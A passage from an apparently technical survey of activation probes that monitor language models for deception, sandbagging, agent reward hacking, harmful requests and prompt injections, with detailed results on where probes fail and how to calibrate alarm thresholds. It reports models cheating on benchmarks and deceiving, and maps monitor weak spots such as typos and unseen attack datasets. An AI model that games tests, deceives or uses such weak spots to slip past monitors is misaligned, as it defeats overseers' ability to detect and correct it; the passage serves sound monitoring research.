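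Training on many kinds of lies at once may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes transferred well among statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Moustafa and colleagues later added omissions and exaggerations to their training data, but the mixture of all three lie types was not the best training set for any of their four test sets. The two findings are compatible because Ying and colleagues included each test domain in the joint training and Moustafa and colleagues did not. The joint-training result shows that one linear probe can cover many known kinds of lies, but it provides much less evidence about kinds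 that nobody has collected.

Some of the failures may also reflect disagreements about what deception is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. One trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so automatically, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a false statement may be honest. Ying and colleagues built a test where true statements count as lies because the user has asked for false ones, so a probe that detects literal falsehood should do badly on it.

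### Finding the part of the signal that transfers

A probe might fail on new lies because its training data contain no signal shared with the new setting, or because it relies on the wrong signals. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-playing scenarios and tested them on the two insider-trading tasks and sandbagging.

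They calculated the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They then built up a small set of components, at each step adding the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test scenario. The probe's weights still came entirely from the role-playing data, and they measured the final AUROC on test examples that they had not used to choose components. On average, they needed 15 components for the insider-trading report, 14 for sandbagging and 8 for the follow-up question about insider trading.

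| AUROC of a probe using | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model, trained on role-play | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels, trained on role-play | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, trained on the target itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the follow-up question, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, and choosing components made little difference.

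The labelled search shows what is possible, but a developer can't run it without examples of the target. Several simpler rules for choosing components failed. Taking the components with the most variance did much worse on the two harder targets. Taking those with the largest weights in the role-playing probe was no better than using all the activations, which suggests that the probe relies on features specific to its training scenarios. Even the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target did not work reliably with weights fitted to the role-playing data, and on sandbagging they gave an AUROC below 0.5.

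The most successful rule without target labels used GPT-5-mini to judge the components. For each one, it read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and the 19 that scored 6 twice became the new basis. This basis closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the labelled search on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. A developer using this rule could not have known in advance which improvement to expect.

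The study covers one small model and one training set. It also excluded 766 of the 1,995 replies in the four datasets because GPT-4o had labelled them ambiguous, but a monitor in use has to score ambiguous replies too.

### Training on text the model did not write

Many deception probes are trained on off-policy data, meaning replies written by researchers or other models. A model's own replies are on-policy data. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025) compared the two for eight behaviours, from using lists to deception and sandbagging, in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*.

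Off-policy training reduced probe performance most where the label depends on the model's intent, as with strategic deception, and less where it depends on something visible in the text, such as a list. Changing the subject or setting reduced performance more than using off-policy examples did. A developer who has to choose may therefore do better with off-policy examples from the right setting than with the model's own replies from a very different one.

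Kirch and colleagues also proposed a test for behaviours that are too rare to collect naturally. The developer gives the model an incentive to produce the behaviour, then checks how well the off-policy probe works on the resulting replies. Probes' success on these incentivised replies correlated strongly with their success on natural ones. On this basis, the team predicted that deception probes may fail in real monitoring. However, the correlation could only be measured on a few behaviours with enough natural examples, so applying it to strategic deception is an extrapolation.

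### Probes for cheating by AI agents

Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key. It is far easier to observe than strategic deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Among other behaviours, the models reasoned about hidden tests and copied remembered solutions when told to solve the problem independently.

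Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, built its probes from simple synthetic examples of code. The method, difference in means, scores text by where its activations fall along the line between the average activations of two groups of examples. According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by a language model that reads the agent's written reasoning.

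This is a substantial shift, from short artificial examples to long runs by capable agents. The technique alone can't explain the success, because Moustafa and colleagues also tried difference in means on their lies, and its AUROC averaged 0.41. More likely, the synthetic code examples share something important with cheating in agent tasks. To find out what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information from its testers.

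That is evidence that the probe detects a general concept of cheating. But neither passage is an instance of cheating, so a probe that scores them highly may raise false alarms on essays about cheating or on honest work that involves a benchmark's rules. These false alarms would matter little for a monitor of coding runs, but more for a monitor of a general chatbot.

Frequent cheating also makes the alarms more useful. If half of all runs involve hacking, and a probe detects 58% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, then 85% of its alarms will be correct. The same probe would be nearly useless on the invented chat service from the first section. But frequent cheating also leaves fewer honest runs. Where 96% of runs involve hacking, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 honest ones, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

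*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* reports a less optimistic result for agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. Training on reward-hacking examples made the agents more likely to exploit shortcuts, especially where the environment offered them. Activation scores were not enough to manage the problem without information about the agent's situation.

### Predicting which probes will transfer

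A high AUROC on familiar data would not have distinguished the probes that succeeded from those that failed. Goyal and colleagues' probes averaged 0.99 on familiar data but fell to 0.67 in new situations. Success on another model is also weak evidence that a probe will work. The original recipe worked on sandbagging with Llama-3.3-70B but had an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging by Gemma 2 9B.

Ying and colleagues found a statistic that accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer between their datasets. It is the cosine similarity between the weights of two probes, one trained on the old domain and one on the new, adjusted for how activations vary in the test data. This is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Calculating it requires labelled examples from the new domain, and a developer who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

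A developer who lacks labelled lies of the right kind can still inspect what the probe responds to. Yoo and Skapars' judge and Goodfire's search for high-scoring texts both do this, and can expose a probe that depends on a stock phrase or a prompt. The incentivised replies in Kirch and colleagues' test give more direct evidence, but only if the incentive produces behaviour similar to what the developer fears. Developers can also test transfer by holding out entire datasets during development, which is more common for harmful-request probes, but this covers only kinds of lies that someone has already collected.

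False alarms are easier to forecast because honest examples don't require a deceptive model. The developer can collect fiction, truthful answers from company spokespeople and honest agent reports, then run the probe on them at the threshold chosen on chat. If the probe flagged 9% of 300 independent replies from one of these settings, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to show that the 1% false-positive rate measured on chat does not apply there.

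## Harmful-request probes tested on whole datasets they never saw

Researchers have published dozens of datasets of harmful requests, which are much easier to collect than a language model's lies. A developer can therefore test a probe on a dataset that wasn't used to train it. Probes do much worse on these datasets than on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, and the gap varies widely between datasets.

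### Why a random split is too easy

Researchers usually pool several datasets, shuffle the examples, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. Each test example therefore shares its source with many training examples, and often its length, style and template too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this matters using 18 public datasets. They contain about 105,000 texts, including ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or other material the model processes).

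After merging two similar datasets, Fomin had 17. Six contain only harmful requests and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can label everything in those eleven correctly by recognising the dataset. One of the harmful datasets consists of about 10,000 attempts to extract a password, all preceded by the same system message about that password. A probe could classify them correctly just by detecting the message. A classifier using the same activations identified the right dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

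Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Run the probe on the missing dataset and record its scores.
4. Return the dataset and repeat with the next one, until each has been left out once.

Fomin's linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. For three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.83 and 0.92. Testing on the official test sets did not show this drop, because they come from the same sources as the training data. For one dataset, half harmful and half benign, the probe classified 94.5% of the official test set correctly when its training data included that source, but 69.1% of the dataset when that source was held out.

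Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data and deleting the directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets. None changed average accuracy by more than two percentage points. Deleting those directions raised detection by 21 points on a set of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on attacks hidden in the output of software tools, which suggests that the directions also carry information about harm.

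Even leave-one-dataset-out testing can be slightly too easy. About 10% of Fomin's texts, all benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so holding out one copy leaves the other in the training data.

### Five probes on 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) extended the test to 29 datasets and 168,440 texts, about a third of them harmful. It compared five probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest was a linear probe on the last token of the user's message. With a random split, it had an AUROC of 0.998 and detected 97.4% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The equal-spread formula from signal detection theory predicts 96% from that AUROC, which is close to the measured rate. However, the probe's AUROC was lower on new datasets.

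| Probe, tested on held-out datasets | Mean AUROC (standard deviation) | Mean detection rate at 1% false positives | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 (0.164) | 38.9% | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 (0.127) | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.844 (0.131) | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| Attention, weighted average of all tokens | 0.918 (0.057) | 46.3% | 81.0% |
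| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 (0.084) | 44.3% | 82.1% |

The AUROCs and detection rates cover only the seven datasets that contain both harmful and benign texts, while the accuracies cover all 29. The detection rates are inflated because the team reset the threshold on each held-out dataset to give a 1% false-positive rate.

Detection rates varied widely across datasets. The last-token probe detected 93.5% of harmful texts in SafeGuard, 34% in Deepset, 14% in Qualifire and 0.5% in AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents. The AgentDojo figure is unreliable because only about 50 of the dataset's 5,000 texts are benign, too few to set a threshold for 1% false positives. But the probe also detected only 2.4% of harmful texts in BIPIA, which has about 700 benign texts.

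False-positive rates varied just as much. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe flagged 0.1% of a set of Python exercises and 99.6% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. All five probes flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT.

The ranking of the probes changed with the dataset:

| Held-out dataset | Linear, last token | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
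| xLAM, harmless tool use: false-positive rate | 93% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| InjecAgent, attacks in tool output: detection rate | 100% | 56% | 7% |
| LLMail, attacks in emails: detection rate | 79% | 23% | 22% |
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password: detection rate | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests: detection rate | 43% | 64% | 68% |

MultiMax had the highest accuracy overall but came last of the five on InjecAgent, where the last-token probe came first. The last-token probe detected every attack there, but this is weak evidence that it recognises attacks, because it also flagged nearly all the harmless tool use in xLAM. It may have been reacting to the format of tool calls.

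The choice of metric also changed the probes' ranking. Pooling the scores from all seven mixed datasets into one AUROC puts the linear probe on the last 16 tokens first, at 0.845, and lowers the small neural network from 0.844 to 0.747. Each held-out dataset has its own trained probe, and different probes' scores may not be on the same scale. Fomin's figure of 0.912 also comes from pooled scores, so it reflects both poor ranking within datasets and score shifts between them.

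### The effect of ordinary typos

A probe can also fail on requests like those it was trained on if they contain typos. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, such as a neighbouring letter on the keyboard or a full stop in place of a question mark. With a random split, the last-token probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many harmful texts. The team had already reset the threshold for the misspelled texts, so recalibration could not recover the loss.

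Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the language model's replies to clean and misspelled prompts, including some with far more errors, and judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. But a typo rotates the activation vector at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average. This effect shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so errors near the end of a message matter most to a probe that reads only the last token.

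Reading more tokens mostly solved the typo problem. The three probes that use the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. With every second word misspelled, the attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4 points, and the neural network that averages all tokens lost 17. Another remedy was to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message and retrain the last-token probe to read the end of that text. The retrained probe detected 98.7% of harmful texts with the original set of typos, but on held-out datasets without typos, this remedy only raised the mean detection rate from 38.9% to 47.2%.

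David and colleagues chose the errors as a stress test and did not match them to real users' mistakes. The 12-point loss is therefore evidence of a weakness, but predicting the loss on live traffic would require a sample of real messages.

### Trigger words and instruction style

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops with less varied training data. They trained probes for seven language models, each on one benign dataset, Alpaca, and one of two harmful datasets. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. However, they detected only 0% to 43% of requests in two unfamiliar harmful datasets, and falsely flagged 5% to 21% of requests in an unfamiliar benign one. Probes for larger language models did not reliably do better.

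More varied training data seems to help. Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B detected 91% of AdvBench, one of those two harmful datasets, while Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model detected 15% and 42%. Training on a similar dataset accounted for some of that success. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average detection on the two fell from 71% to 45%. Developers should therefore hold out closely related datasets as a group to predict performance on a new kind of request.

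Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of single words and short phrases to see whether recognising words was enough to do well on the original test. Most of these classifiers were more than 95% accurate on familiar datasets. High accuracy on that test is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm itself, although the result does not prove that the probes use the same words.

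For more direct evidence, they used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests from two of the datasets, and the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The content was harmless both times, so most of these false alarms came from the style of the request. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

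In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing lexical cues reduced probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC that low means the probes nearly always scored harmless texts above harmful ones, so the altered texts probably contained other cues that the probes associated with the opposite class.

These failures do not show that activations lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether requests were harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found that a linear boundary could separate harmful from harmless requests in 12 models. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that a detector built on internal states generalised better to unseen benchmarks than safety classifiers that generate text. The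 difficulty is getting a probe to use information that also identifies harm in other datasets.

Replacing the probe with a text classifier would not necessarily help. Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, both at a 3% false-positive rate. Llama Guard detected 97% of harmful requests, compared with 64% for the probe, but 27% of injections hidden in emails and other material, compared with 60% for the probe.

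### Surface controls

A developer can estimate what activations add beyond the text by training a text-only classifier on the same labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the best such baseline's score from the probe's score. The difference can be very small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using weighted word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of a probe for sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B.

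The comparison with a text classifier needs repeating on a new dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 for probes trained and tested on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. XSTest uses alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts, so the probes were detecting something beyond vocabulary. On OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier, so one probe led by only 0.03. A developer has good reason to distrust a test in which the probe fails to beat a text classifier, but beating it on familiar data doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on other data.

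Probes can also pick up surface cues other than words. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* examines a probe for an AI agent that operates websites from screenshots. The probe separated clean screens from screens with a malicious banner almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). But a banner of scrambled, meaningless text could produce a similar result, so the probe may mainly have detected that a banner was present. For attacks hidden in a page's code or in tool output, a baseline using only four metadata values separated the clean and attacked cases.

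*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes metadata baselines and visually matched banners as standard controls for such probes. It also shows how a poor control can mislead. The probe's AUROC was only 0.537 for a benign banner with the same shape as the malicious one but a different colour, length and tone, which would suggest that the probe ignores harmless banners. For a control banner that also matched the colour, font, position and approximate length, its AUROC against clean screens was 0.993. The probe could still partly distinguish the malicious banner from this control (AUROC 0.718), although with 20 examples of each the margin of error is roughly 0.16.

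For text probes, the equivalent control is a pair of requests with the same style and vocabulary but different intent. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) matches benign requests to harmful ones in this way, and describes activation probes as detecting risk rather than judging context. If that is right, their alarms would be better suited to triggering a second check than to blocking a request.

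### Whether the geometry of activations gives a warning

Surface controls require new test examples. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, instead look at how a property fits into the activations as a whole. They propose three diagnostics:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the variation in activations that a linear function of the property explains. An ordinary probe predicts the property from the activations, and this does the opposite.
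- Spectral concentration measures how far the directions of greatest variation are linear functions of the property.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation tests a probe under new conditions, such as images in a different visual style.

The first test of the diagnostics was a simulation where the properties were two known numbers. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly even from an untrained, random network, once the network was about 100 units wide. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about a property. At a width of 1,024, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network but fell well short of the ideal.

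However, reverse predictivity is a poor warning sign for a safety probe. In the same simulation, a network trained without the penalty had a reverse predictivity of only 0.78, but its probes transferred as well as those of the network with 0.99. A low value is also normal when activations represent many things besides harm. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful and benign averages are 4 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, a probe could have an AUROC of 0.998, although the label would explain only 0.1% of the variation. Spectral concentration has the same limitation, since the directions of greatest variation may represent topic or language. Out-of-distribution generalisation is more useful, but measuring it for a harmful-request probe means testing the probe on a held-out dataset.

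### Forecasting performance on one new source

The mean result across held-out datasets can be a poor forecast of the result on a new one. For the last-token probe in *Latent Undertow*, the mean false-positive rate across the 13 benign datasets was 22%, but only one of the 13 rates was within ten percentage points of that. Nine were below 10%, and two were above 90%.

The mean AUROC does not predict detection rates any better. For the last-token probe, the equal-spread formula converts the mean AUROC of 0.814 to a detection rate of 14% at 1% false positives, but the actual mean was 39%. Because the formula is not linear, a few datasets with excellent detection raise the mean rate far above the one calculated from the mean AUROC. Even 39% is a poor prediction for individual datasets, where the rate ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%.

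The spread across datasets is a better guide to performance on a new source than the mean. If a new source is no more unusual than the seven mixed datasets, its detection rate is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eighth among them. It then has a 1 in 8 chance of being lower than all seven and a 1 in 8 chance of being higher, so the range from 0.5% to 93.5% is only a 75% prediction interval. Similarly, a new benign source has a 2 in 14 chance of a false-positive rate above 92.7%, the second highest of the 13. Adding more datasets would make the mean more precise, but the next source could still be far from it.

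This calculation treats the datasets as a random sample of possible sources, which they are not. A developer who knows something about the new source should give more weight to similar datasets. For an agent that uses software tools, the results on APIGen-MT and xLAM matter much more than those on creative writing. Similarity is only a rough guide, though. Fomin's probe detected 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench, even though both contain direct harmful requests.

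Results on the same held-out dataset can also change when the training data change. On OpenOrca, a dataset of benign instructions, Fomin's probe had a false-positive rate of 2%, while David and colleagues' last-token probe, which read the same layer of the same model, had a rate of 39%. David and colleagues used a different mixture of training datasets and a different training procedure, so a developer who changes either should repeat the held-out tests.

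A developer who knows the mix of sources in future traffic can estimate the overall false-positive rate by multiplying each source's rate by its share of benign traffic and adding the results. If 1% of the invented service's 10 million exchanges resembled APIGen-MT, they would produce nearly 100,000 false alarms at the last-token probe's rate, ten times as many as the service expected from all its traffic. A developer who found this in testing before release could raise the threshold, but the average detection rate of 39% already includes that kind of adjustment, and the detection rate for a new kind of attack could be almost anywhere in the range.

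## Probe scores turned into alarms on four benchmarks

David and colleagues reset the threshold on every held-out dataset, so their results show how much a probe could detect if its developer knew that dataset's benign scores. In practice, the developer must set the threshold beforehand, using a limited number of benign examples. Gao set thresholds this way on four benchmarks and compared the results with the intended false-positive rates. One of the benchmarks comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who also measured how much a few examples from the target setting improve a probe.

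### A probe for high-stakes requests

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation, matching the two in tone, language and approximate length. The team removed ambiguous texts and those that relied most on giveaway words such as "crisis" or "minor".

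The six test datasets contained harmful requests to a chatbot, conversations involving software tools, medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual attempts to provoke harmful replies. Their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic texts. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and a mean AUROC of about 0.92 across the six datasets.

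The difference in vocabulary between training and test data did not predict this drop well. The multilingual attacks were closer to the training data in word use than any other test set, but the probe's AUROC on them was 0.90, compared with 0.95 on the harmful requests. The probe missed many high-stakes cases involving software tools, such as one where a routine request for a stock price mattered only because the agent worked for a trading company. On the mental health posts, it raised false alarms on very short texts without context, such as "What's the schedule?"

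The test was also easier than deployment because it left out some texts that a deployed monitor would have to score. GPT-4o labelled the test texts by rating their stakes from 1 to 10, and the team dropped every text it rated between 4 and 7.

In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. Under the equal-spread model, AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 correspond to detection rates of 33%, 45% and 63% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The measured rate without target examples was 43%, not 33%, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gain. Probes trained on both synthetic texts and target examples did better than probes trained on target examples alone, even when there were 256 target examples.

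Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and a developer looking for rare misbehaviour may not have 16 real cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers, using between 1 and 10 positive cases. They compared adding an equal number of negative cases with adding all those available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negative cases raised the AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty.

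The benefit did not fully carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative emails raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection by 3 points. They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positive cases this way helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but increasing them 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated texts.

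A handful of harmful cases can therefore help train a probe, but they are too few to measure its detection rate accurately. With ten harmful test cases, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

### How many benign examples a threshold needs

Benign examples from the target setting are easier to collect, and the false-positive rate depends only on them. If the threshold is set to the lowest value that at most 5% of the benign calibration examples exceed, it is about as likely to be slightly too low as slightly too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them negative. The true false-positive rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

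Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one error rate below a limit while making the other as low as possible. Tong and colleagues showed how to set a threshold that keeps the first error rate below its limit with a chosen level of confidence, whatever the distribution of the scores. Gao used the same approach.

Let α be the highest false-positive rate that the developer will accept, and let t be the score that exactly a share α of all benign cases exceed. The developer does not know t. They collect m independent benign scores and set the threshold at the r-th highest, raising an alarm only for scores above it. The true false-positive rate is greater than α only if this threshold is below t, which means that fewer than r of the m scores are above t. Each score has a probability α of being above t, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution:

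P(false-positive rate > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of m. The developer picks the largest r that keeps this probability at or below δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the limit. For r = 1, only the term (1 − α)ᵐ remains. It is at most δ when

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 5%, so the minimum number of benign cases is 29 for a 10% limit, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, even a threshold set at the highest observed score can't ensure with 95% confidence that the limit is met.

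Meeting the minimum still leaves the threshold much stricter than necessary. A new benign score is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps around the calibration scores, and r of those gaps are above the threshold, so the false-positive rate averages r / (m + 1). The table shows how much this lowers the detection rate of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 and equally spread scores when the limit is 5%. The detection rates assume that the false-positive rate equals its average.

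| Benign calibration cases | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Highest score | 1.4% | 60% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 64% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 39th highest | 3.9% | 75% |
| Unlimited | Exact | 5.0% | 78% |

With 69 cases, uncertainty about the benign scores lowers detection by 18 percentage points. The developer can recover this loss by using more benign data, without changing the probe.

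### From steps to tasks

The calculation requires independent cases, and the scores within one agent task are not independent. It also matters whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole task. For a false-positive rate of p per step and n independent steps, an innocent task's chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per step, the chance of at least one alarm rises from the 40% calculated earlier for ten steps to 64% for twenty. Both figures assume that the steps are independent. Without independence, the chance over n steps with an alarm rate of p per step can be as low as p, if the same tasks set off an alarm at every step, or as high as np (up to 100%), if no task sets off more than one.

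A task of ten independent steps has a false-alarm rate within 5% only if the rate per step is at most about 0.51%. Guaranteeing that rate takes 585 independent benign steps. It is simpler to score each task by its highest step score and choose the threshold from at least 59 benign tasks. This works however the steps within a task depend on one another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* calibrates on whole outputs for the same reason.

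The calibration tasks also need to be about as long as future ones. If the steps are independent, a threshold that flags 5% of ten-step tasks will flag almost 10% of twenty-step tasks.

### Four benchmarks with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao chose thresholds for limits of 5% and 10%, each at 95% confidence, and then ran the monitors on separate test data. The benchmarks asked four different questions:

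- Is a request high-stakes? This test used McKenzie and colleagues' data.
- Will Llama-3.2-3B refuse a request? The monitor had to predict this before the model wrote anything.
- Will an AI agent carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in material it reads? This test used AgentDojo.
- Will an agent fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records? This test used ST-WebAgentBench.

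For each benchmark, Gao compared a probe, a monitor that used only visible information, and a combination of the two. The table shows results for the combined monitor on the first two benchmarks and for the probe alone on the agents.

| Benchmark | AUROC | 5% limit: actual false-positive rate | 5% limit: detection | 10% limit: actual false-positive rate | 10% limit: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
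| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both limits, and none did. The first two analyses were retrospective because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks, so only the agent tests were full forecasts.

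Activations clearly helped on the first two benchmarks. At the 5% limit, adding the probe to the text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% on high-stakes requests. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 15 to 43 percentage points. On refusals, detection rose from 61% to 72%, and it was still 71% when Gao excluded requests that also appeared in the training data.

The web-agent benchmark had only 23 benign calibration cases, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% false-positive limit or the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm and its false-positive rate is zero, so counting this benchmark as a success would be misleading.

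A developer with so few cases could set a threshold by assuming a distribution. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for data that follow bell curves, with no minimum sample size. Its motivating example is a set of lung cancer cases with only 31 patients in the class where errors mattered most. If benign scores follow a bell curve, 23 of them are enough to set a threshold for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, at about 2.33 sample standard deviations above the sample mean.

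The assumption is riskier when the limit is lower. Suppose the developer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, but the scores follow the heavier-tailed logistic distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean would have a false-positive rate of 1.4% instead of 1.0%, still well within 5%. A threshold meant for 0.1% would have a rate of 0.37%, nearly four times the limit.

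### Comparing the detection formula with the results

The next table tests the equal-spread formula from signal detection theory against Gao's results, using two predictions. The forecast uses the average false-positive rate for the chosen threshold, r / (m + 1), which a developer can calculate before release. The other prediction uses the false-positive rate that Gao measured on the test data. Both use the AUROC from the test data, which a real forecast would not have.

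| Benchmark and limit | Forecast detection | Predicted from the actual false-positive rate | Observed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, 5% | 60% | 48% | 64% |
| High-stakes requests, 10% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Refusals, 5% | 61% | 57% | 72% |
| Refusals, 10% | 76% | 79% | 78% |

On high-stakes requests, an AUROC of 0.957 corresponds to a d' of 2.43. The actual false-positive rate of 0.66% puts the threshold 2.48 standard deviations above the benign mean, just above the harmful mean. The formula therefore predicts that the monitor detects 48% of harmful cases, but it detected 64%.

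This difference is weaker evidence against the formula than it looks, because the 0.66% false-positive rate probably reflects only 2 false alarms. All of Gao's rates for this benchmark are multiples of 1/302, and the analysis groups cases by medical specialty, so the test set is probably McKenzie and colleagues' 604 medical records. Half of those are high-stakes, so 0.66% would be 2 of the 302 benign records. The formula would predict the observed 64% if the true false-positive rate were 1.9%. At that rate, 302 benign records would produce about 6 false alarms on average, but 2 or fewer about 7% of the time.

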